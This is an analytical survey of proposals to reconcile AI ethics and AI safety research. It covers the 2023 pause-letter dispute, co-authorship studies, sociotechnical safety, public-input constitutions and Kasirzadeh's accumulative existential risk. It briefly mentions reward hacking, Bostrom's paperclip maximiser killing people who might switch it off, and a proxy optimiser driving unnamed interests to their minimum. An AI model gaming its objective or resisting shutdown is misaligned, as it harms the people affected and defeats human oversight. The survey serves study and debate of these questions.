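# Proposals to reconcile AI ethics and AI safety

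## The dispute and how divided the two fields are

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Researchers in AI ethics study bias, injustice and lack of accountability, mostly in AI systems already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores defendants for a judge. Researchers in AI safety try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. They have historically concentrated on technical failure, misuse and loss of control, and some work mainly on existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's potential.

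AI safety and AI ethics developed separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what a machine far more intelligent than people might do, and then to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned such worries into engineering problems. One of these is reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to suspect the institution behind it and the unequal society that produced its data.

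In 2023, AI ethics and AI safety researchers quarrelled in public over whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Several proposals for reconciling them followed. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in an editorial that year for widening AI safety to include the society around a system. Atoosa Kasirzadeh described "accumulative risk", in which smaller harms weaken a society until some event makes it collapse. Other researchers want the two groups to work together on accountability and concentrated power. How much these proposals can achieve depends on what the quarrel was about and how far apart the two groups are.

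### The pause letter and the reply

The dispute came to a head over the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It has 31,810 signatures. Its best-known lines are about "loss of control of our civilization" and minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But it also raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs, and called for new regulators, audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. Most ethics researchers could have endorsed that part of the letter. The first work the letter cites is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit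 Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

The four replied on 31 March. They agreed with several recommendations, noting that they had proposed some of them in 2021, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a longer extract, which Axbom (2023) reposted, they warned that it is dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They also objected that people who talk about digital minds credit the machine with agency, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". According to the summary above the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter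 in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, where she called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

A second round began on 30 May. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and others, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June the editors of *Nature* responded with a piece quoted at length in *Big bang, low bar*, a later paper on how to assess such risks. The editors wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

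Much of the hostility came from a disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, identify this as one of the root differences. People on the safety side generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents beyond anyone's control, while people on the ethics side generally think this is negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if possible at all. This disagreement shapes their opinions about urgency, funding and each other's good faith. Someone who puts the probability near zero will question the motives of the people raising the alarm, while someone who puts it at one in ten will think that working only on biased algorithms neglects a possible catastrophe.

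### The distraction argument

The complaint is older than the letter. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a 2016 newspaper article by Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called the fear of superintelligent machines "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". As an argument it has three premises:

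1. Attention, talent and money for dealing with the harms of AI are scarce.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms therefore get less remedy, at the expense of the people who already suffer them.

Few people on either side deny the first premise. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) even defines the divide as a struggle over how to allocate scarce attention, preparedness and funding. The main disagreement is over the second premise, which holds only if the total supply of these resources does not grow. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the opposing view that people alarmed by one AI risk may be more willing to listen to concerns about another.

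Another version of the complaint doesn't depend on a fixed pool. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the first draft of a paper by Bristow and colleagues, describes how technology companies gain from talk of existential risk, which makes their products sound immensely powerful and so helps them attract investors and recruits and shape regulation. Present harms could then grow even if nobody worried about them any less. Some critics object only to the share of attention that long-term risks get. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that works on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), but thinks that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need governing.

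Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 members of the public: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across topics. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome, the likelihood of the outcome, or its impact if it happened; the June experiment covered all three.

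The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

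One contrary result came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale (corrected P = 0.051, just above the usual threshold). In June, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.11 points (uncorrected P = 0.45). This implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop as large as the one in May unlikely. But the experiments differed, because participants in May rated one statement for each kind of outcome and those in June rated all of them.

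This is good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make the public care less about bias or lost jobs, but it barely bears on the claim about resources. Participants rated each risk on its own scale and could rate them all high, whereas a foundation with one grant to give or a minister with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also gave participants the headlines to read, but on a real front page one AI story may displace another. Testing the second premise on funders and legislators will require tracking grants and committee time.

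### What a bridge would join

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three meanings of "bridging" the divide. The first is joining the communities, so that their members meet, publish together and share institutions. The second is reconciling worldviews, which involves moral and political values. Bristow and colleagues find that the values in safety research are mainly utilitarian and take future generations into account, while ethics research gives priority to the people who bear the heaviest burdens now. The third is finding research problems that both fields need to solve, such as how to tell what an opaque model is doing.

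Two people may work on the same problem for incompatible reasons and never meet. Based on a study of 3,555 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for bridging the problems the two fields work on. They doubt that merging the communities would be desirable, since separate groups can pursue separate lines of inquiry. They call their approach critical bridging, which means working on shared problems while openly stating the remaining disagreements.

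Scholars had tried to reconcile the two sides well before 2023. Baum wanted to draw the division instead between people who develop AI for society's benefit and those who pursue it for its intellectual interest. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that policies on today's issues could shape long-term outcomes, and that people working on those issues could use forecasting by researchers focused on the long term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, replaced the two labels with four scales: how advanced the AI is, how far off its impacts are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. This allowed for a neglected topic, the lasting effects of present systems. Another proposal borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which parties agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons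 for it. Bristow and colleagues went furthest and called the two camps stereotypes, saying that the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people's views.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tested whether researchers cross freely between the two camps, as they should if the camps were only stereotypes. Their test covers communities, the first of the three senses. They started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those whose main contribution was in neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are on the safety list, so 1 is pure safety, 0 is pure ethics, and anything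 between is "mixed". Authors are scored in the same way, based on their papers. Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations are between authors in the same field. The share would be about half if authors chose partners without regard to field, based on the group sizes that the reported percentages imply. Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects 16.9% of pairs with one author in each field, compared with an expected 21.5% if the field labels were distributed at random over the same network.

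The second finding is less striking when compared with the figures within each field. Five steps connect 23.6% of safety pairs but only 15.0% of ethics pairs, so ethics researchers are slightly harder to connect with each other than with safety researchers. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs (33.8%) and the average within fields (34.8%) is no longer statistically significant. Some of the apparent distance between the fields probably comes from the loose connections among ethics researchers.

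Roytburg and Miller also claim that the links between the fields are fragile because they depend on a few people. They found the shortest chain of ties between each safety author and each ethics author and counted how many of these chains run through the best-connected authors. They compared this count with those from two artificial networks, one with the field labels shuffled and one with the ties redrawn at random while each author kept the same number.

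| Share of shortest cross-field paths | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Ties redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths when the field labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody, and about five percentage points are specific to safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller present the collapse to zero after the removal of 100 authors as a sign of extreme fragility, but it also happens in both artificial networks. Their better evidence is that removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one field from 83.1% to 90.7%. Prolific authors do hold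 a disproportionate share of the cross-field ties, but 400 people are about 9% of the network, much more than a handful.

The sorting of authors is a bigger problem. By the keyword score, 51.0% of authors with two or more papers are mixed, 27.0% are pure safety and 22.0% are pure ethics. But Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. That cannot be right on their own definitions, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. The shared paper would put the same keywords on both records. Every cross-field tie must therefore involve a mixed author, and the percentages add up only if all or many of the mixed authors are assigned to one field or the other. Co-authors also tend to get the same label because they share a paper, which raises the 83.1%.

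The 51.0% figure is no more reliable. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so an ethics paper about testing a hiring tool could be counted as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers are mixed, but an author is classed as mixed after just one such paper, or after one ethics paper and one safety paper.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety researchers often publish their newest work as preprints and blog posts. The sample therefore covers safety work that gets into large conferences, including methods for making a language model less likely to produce harmful text. It probably includes few researchers who write mainly about extinction, so the people who fell out in 2023 may well be further apart than this network suggests.

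## Widening AI safety to include society: Lazar and Nelson

In July 2023, four months after the pause letter, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published the editorial "AI safety on whose terms?" in the journal *Science*. Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University. Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and had led work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They wanted AI safety researchers to work on much of what ethics researchers already studied. This account of their case relies on a summary in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), the notice *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* from Lazar's laboratory, and a passage quoted in Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024).

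Lazar and Nelson argued that a purely technical agenda leaves out what AI companies owe the public and how societies should govern a technology that may transform them. They also pointed to years of research on how people use unchecked digital technology to gain power and profit at the expense of rights and democracy, and concluded that making AI safe includes protecting those values. They proposed a sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people, institutions, incentives and power relations around it. A model that does well in the laboratory may still do harm in a welfare office where nobody has time to check its output.

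Some engineers already work this way. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) draws on system safety, a field whose practitioners have studied accidents in automated systems for decades and assume that software design alone can't make a system safe. The paper applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers like those ranked highly. The raters see isolated examples, but many harms appear only once people use the system. In one influential project, the developers let hired raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", so nobody took responsibility for what the words meant.

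Lazar co-organised a workshop at Stanford on 16 and 17 November 2023 to bring safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and accountability. Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes several attempts to put the approach into practice. Shalaleh Rismani presented a method from safety engineering in which analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then map who controls which part of the system and work out how each control could fail. The method suits a system with a defined job but is harder to apply to a chatbot, because analysts have to know in advance which losses matter.

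Another speaker, Shazeda Ahmed, described AI safety as a close-knit community with its own forums, forecasting sites and career advice. This helped the field grow quickly, but a community whose members think alike may overlook what other people care about. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued that safety researchers' own mathematics shows why overlooking those concerns is dangerous.

### What happens to people the objective leaves out

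*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world but can tell a machine about only some of them. She wants more of every feature, but resources are limited, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The machine maximises a proxy, a score calculated only from the features she named. Lowering an unnamed feature doesn't reduce this score, and it frees resources for the named ones. So if the process settles into a final state, every unnamed feature is at its minimum.

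How bad this is for her depends on two conditions:

1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states that give her at least *u* must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Diminishing returns from each feature are enough to ensure this, given some further technical assumptions.
2. At least one unnamed feature must be able to fall far enough.

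When the first condition holds, the outcome can be "arbitrarily" bad, meaning that for any level of utility, however low, the machine eventually takes her below it if the floor for the unnamed feature is low enough.

At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted the same mathematics, replacing one person who cares about many features with many people who each care about a different one. Under this reading, leaving someone out of the objective makes that person worse off than before the machine started.

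Suppose four groups share 100 units equally, and each group's benefit is the square root of its units. Each group has 25 units, so total benefit is 20. An optimiser that counts only three of the groups gives them 33.3 units each and the fourth nothing. Those three groups gain, but total benefit falls to 17.3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a mathematically equivalent example of a content recommendation system, with ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being in place of the groups. If the designers count only ad revenue and engagement quality, total benefit is 14.1 instead of a possible 20.

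The fourth group in this example can't lose more than its 25 units. Its losses could grow without limit only if the optimiser could push it below zero, for instance by running up a debt of 200 units in its name so that the others could have 100 each.

The result also assumes that the groups' interests are independent, so that the optimiser can take from the fourth group without reducing what the other three get. If the fourth group's work produces much of the stock, and only 60 units remain when it gets nothing, the other three would have 20 each, less than they started with. The optimiser would then do better to keep the fourth group supplied. Workshop audience members raised this objection and asked how well the formal model fits real systems. Exclusion also does a group little harm if the people whose interests do count want the same things. Hadfield-Menell's argument is therefore strongest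 for groups that have unusual needs and that nobody powerful depends on.

Including more people is only one remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm disappears if the machine leaves unchanged every feature its objective doesn't name, though they admit this is difficult when the list of features is long and unknown. Asking the people affected is one way to find out what the list should include. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can keep gaining if she updates the objective regularly, provided the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than she can react. On that reasoning, developers should consult the public repeatedly.

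### Asking the public to write the rules

Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an early test of public participation at the workshop. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model ranks possible answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers use the rankings to train the final model. Anthropic's staff had previously chosen the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements, and then took the 95 ideas with the broadest support.

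They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's and put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, with an implied win rate of about 53%. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, though Valenzuela and Harding call the differences relatively small.

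The experiment shows that a developer can use public input without making a noticeably less capable model. It is weaker evidence that participants got the behaviour they asked for, because Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of AI constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated this. Huang and colleagues also limited the public's input by screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI and removing proposals that training on a constitution could not deliver, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

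*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this with a score that multiplies the rates of agreement in two opinion groups, which an algorithm found in the votes. A statement that 90% of one group and 40% of the other accept scores 0.36, below the cut-off of 0.723. But the score protects only minorities large and distinct enough for the algorithm to find. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement and everyone else accepts it, it scores 0.81 and goes into the constitution. The people who reject it could end up like the fourth group in the example above.

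OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) later tried something similar in more countries. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of contentious prompts. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

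Workshop participants had asked what developers should do when the public disagrees. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at least recorded such disagreement by releasing the criteria that OpenAI's participants wrote and rated for 986 prompts, including criteria that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

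Anthropic published a new, 79-page constitution in January 2026. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that it doesn't mention the company's own experiment in public participation. He credits Anthropic with being open about its intentions but argues that publishing rules doesn't make a company accountable to the people who live under them. Anthropic also asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but a survey doesn't give users a vote on the rules.

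In all these exercises, the company decides what to do with the answers. Abiri wants public institutions to decide instead. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, observes that a US law dictating what an AI constitution must contain would run into the First Amendment's protection of speech. Lazar and Nelson's question about what companies owe the public therefore remains open, even though companies now consult the public more often.

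### Objections to a wider meaning of "safety"

Some people on the safety side think a wider definition confuses separate problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and should have different names. Albergotti agrees, and argues that no single body could do everything well if, for example, the American workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also worries that if "safety" covers the ethnic diversity of AI-generated images, people who dislike that cause may turn against safety work on bioweapons too.

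Nelson replied that the broad meaning came first, in academic research and in technology companies' trust and safety teams, and that the British government narrowed it when it set up its AI Safety Institute. Her reply is about the word's history and doesn't address the practical worry about overstretched institutions. But that worry applies only to counting more harms as safety problems, not to studying institutions. Even someone who cares only about extinction needs to know whether a company under commercial pressure will delay a launch after a worrying test.

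Critics from the ethics side object that "safety" is too weak a word for justice and rights. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) compares this use of the word with the Truman administration's promotion of racial equality as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. He relies on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that condemning lawless violence made lawful violence look legitimate, so reformers ended up modernising the police. Chen fears that campaigners against workplace surveillance and mass data collection will likewise have to settle for audits and reporting requirements.

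Collective Constitutional AI gives this fear some support. Participants could vote on how a chatbot should answer, but not on whether Anthropic should build it or whose data the company should use. However, Chen objects to the label rather than the sociotechnical approach itself. He co-wrote a policy brief in favour of the approach and is policy director of Data & Society, which promotes it.

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) offers a possible answer to both objections. He calls safety a "boundary object", a loosely shared idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. They can still argue about what it covers, as Kamala Harris did at the British government's AI safety summit when she suggested, in a question, that deepfake abuse is "existential" for the woman it threatens. Wang adds that governments can go beyond audits, citing the European Union's bans on some uses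 of AI. Still, people with the means to define a vague word benefit from its vagueness, and Chen describes those most worried about extinction as well funded and well connected.

### The shortage of research with people

A sociotechnical approach needs evidence about how AI affects people, and researchers in both fields collect too little of it. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviews with 17 of them, about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers all valued such research more than they practised it.

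Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines. They also saw less advantage in studying people over using methods such as automated tests. Bo and colleagues estimated this advantage at 0.74 points for sociotechnical researchers considering a serious present harm. It was 0.32 points lower for technical researchers and 0.33 points lower for future harms. If these effects add up, technical researchers considering a serious future harm such as extinction would see almost no advantage (0.09 points).

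Practical obstacles affected every discipline. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3 and difficulty finding participants at 1.8. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Supervisors also discouraged some junior researchers from working with human subjects.

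The survey probably understates the resistance to such research. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Few worked in industry. The interviewees volunteered, so they were probably more interested in research with people than their colleagues were.

Bo and colleagues want funders to budget for the higher cost of this research and universities to offer joint supervision across disciplines. They advise against simply requiring every study to include human participants, because researchers without the right training could respond with "human-washing", adding participants to make a badly designed study look credible.

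## Present harms adding up to catastrophe: Kasirzadeh

A wider meaning of "safety" doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that bias and extinction are different risks. Kasirzadeh answers it in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) by arguing that some of the harms ethics researchers study could combine to cause an existential catastrophe. If so, people who care only about extinction have a reason to prevent those harms. Many researchers had assumed that such harms could not lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said his concerns "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

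### Decisive and accumulative risk

Under Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, existential risk is the possibility that a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently reduces humanity's potential. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips that kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

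Under the accumulative hypothesis, existential risk comes from a series of "smaller, lower-severity disruptions". These gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes "unrecoverable collapse". The two hypotheses differ in how the catastrophe comes about:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
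| Spread | Rapidly, through every important system | Selectively, through clusters of connected systems |
| Course | Accelerates in one direction with nothing to check it | Resilience declines, with partial recoveries, until a trigger brings collapse |

An accumulative catastrophe can also end suddenly, which makes it easy to confuse with a decisive one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one another and share prices plunged within minutes, as a small decisive failure, though it notes that the vulnerability behind such failures builds up beforehand. A better test than suddenness is whether society could have survived the same shock some years earlier. If it could, the accumulated damage matters as much as the trigger.

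### From local disruption to collapse

Kasirzadeh's account of the process draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts produce effects that none of them would produce alone. It begins with local disruptions, such as AI replacing some office workers while most of the gains go to people who are already well off.

The effects then spread between economic, political and military systems. Economic change alters what governments fund and regulate, while military rivalry influences which technologies they develop. Feedback can make the damage worse. For example, a government that expands surveillance may provoke resistance, respond with more surveillance and weaken its democratic institutions. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that overload one system after another, much as the loss of one power station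 can bring down a grid.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

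An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI-driven trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

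### When damage outpaces recovery

The same shock can be harmless at one time and fatal at another. To take an example that is not Kasirzadeh's, suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points. Each year AI-related harms remove 8 points and institutions restore 5, so after *t* years resilience is 100 − 3*t*. The society survives a certain shock if it has at least 40 points left.

In year 10, resilience is 70 and the society survives a shock. In year 20, resilience is exactly 40 and the society barely survives the same shock. A year later, resilience is 37 and the shock is fatal. Raising annual recovery from 5 to 8 keeps resilience at 100 indefinitely, while raising it to 7 delays the danger until after year 60. If recovery stays at 5 but feedback increases the annual damage by half a point each year, resilience falls below 40 as early as year 11.

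The calculation assumes that damage outpaces recovery. Jedlička (2026) challenges this in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes risks worse and that the society in it slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Jedlička also expects the European Union's labour protections to soften shocks that might hit the United States harder.

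Jedlička somewhat overstates his case, because Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance and does allow for partial recoveries. But in her account, resistance leads only to more surveillance, never to a law that limits it. Such laws could raise recovery from 5 to 8 in the example. Jedlička recognises, though, that resistance could also turn into violent conflict and add to the damage. He also warns against survivorship bias, which here means assuming that societies will cope with AI because they coped with earlier technologies.

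### Two objections Kasirzadeh answers

Kasirzadeh argues that this collapse could be existential, even though past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, because the modern world is far more interconnected than any of them were. Kasirzadeh points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic is an awkward example, since the economies it disrupted recovered. A better reply might be that past societies could recover with help from neighbours that had not collapsed, and a global collapse would leave no such neighbours. But the collapse would be permanent only if the survivors also lost the knowledge or resources they needed to rebuild, and the MISTER scenario doesn't establish that they would. The worked example has the same gap, since it treats a shock as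 "fatal" below 40 points of resilience without explaining why resilience could never rise again.

Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that isn't existential. This version is much easier to defend and would justify most of the same precautions.

The other objection is that the model is too complex and unpredictable to use. Kasirzadeh answers that complexity is an advantage because it reflects how AI affects society. She adds that researchers can look for early warning signs and test the hypothesis in computer simulations. But a realistic theory can still be hard to use. A regulator needs to know what to measure and when to intervene, and she leaves setting thresholds to later research. Her reply works better as a case for general preparedness, since measures such as backup power help against many shocks, including ones nobody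 predicted.

### Does the argument reconcile the two sides?

The accumulative hypothesis avoids the disagreement that caused much of the hostility in 2023. Someone who thinks uncontrollable superintelligence is impossible can still believe that disinformation, job losses and insecure infrastructure might together bring down a society. Of the three senses of bridging, the hypothesis best fits the search for shared problems, because people can accept it without joining a different community or adopting different values.

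But Kasirzadeh's argument covers only some of the harms that concern ethics researchers. She grants in a footnote that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications, and her scenario relies heavily on dangers that safety researchers already study, including engineered pathogens and the cyberattack across three continents that sets off the collapse. Discriminatory profiling appears under rights infringement, but no step in the collapse depends on it. A safety researcher could therefore accept the whole scenario and conclude that protecting power grids is the priority.

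Kasirzadeh also gives no probabilities. She sees "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and recommends that safety researchers give both equal attention. But a lack of reasons to rank two hypotheses doesn't make them equally likely. People could end up arguing about the chance of irreversible collapse with little more evidence than they had when they argued about the chance of superintelligence.

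There is also a moral risk that funders who accept Kasirzadeh's argument will treat a harm's contribution to catastrophe as the only reason to prevent it. Suppose an algorithm wrongly cuts the benefits of a few thousand disabled people. Ethics researchers object because this is unjust, whether or not it weakens civilisation. If funders ranked harms by their contribution to collapse, this one would come near the bottom, especially if those affected had little political influence. Kasirzadeh doesn't say that present harms matter only because they could contribute to catastrophe, and her argument can be an extra reason to prevent some of them.

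### Monitoring many systems and controlling a few

Kasirzadeh thinks separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps in which harm can build up unnoticed. She calls this "the risk fragmentation problem" and proposes two kinds of governance to deal with it.

For decisive risks, she wants central oversight of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring, strict rules for development and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For example, an energy regulator might find that most power companies use the same AI model, and a banking regulator might find that most lenders use it too. They would learn that one fault could disrupt both sectors only if they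 shared these findings.

Kasirzadeh doesn't say which body could order a company to change its systems if each sector were within its own safety limits but the combination was dangerous. A monitoring network without the power to order such changes could record the decline but not stop it.

### Vredenburgh's exchange with Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne

Philosophers have also used Kasirzadeh's distinction to question other accounts of existential risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

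1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

On their model, humanity survives if any one of these holds. Vredenburgh objects in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that a technical plateau wouldn't be enough if risk is accumulative, because widespread use of weaker AI could still make institutions fragile.

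She also doubts that accidents would give enough warning to bring about a ban, a route that Cappelen and his co-authors consider more promising than sober reflection. She compares the situation to the financial crisis. For decades banks reduced their cash reserves and borrowed from one another when they ran short, so their problems didn't prompt stricter regulation. The system looked sound until it reached a tipping point. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could withstand a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar ways of measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI. This would partly answer the complexity objection, since a stress test doesn't require predicting the next crisis.

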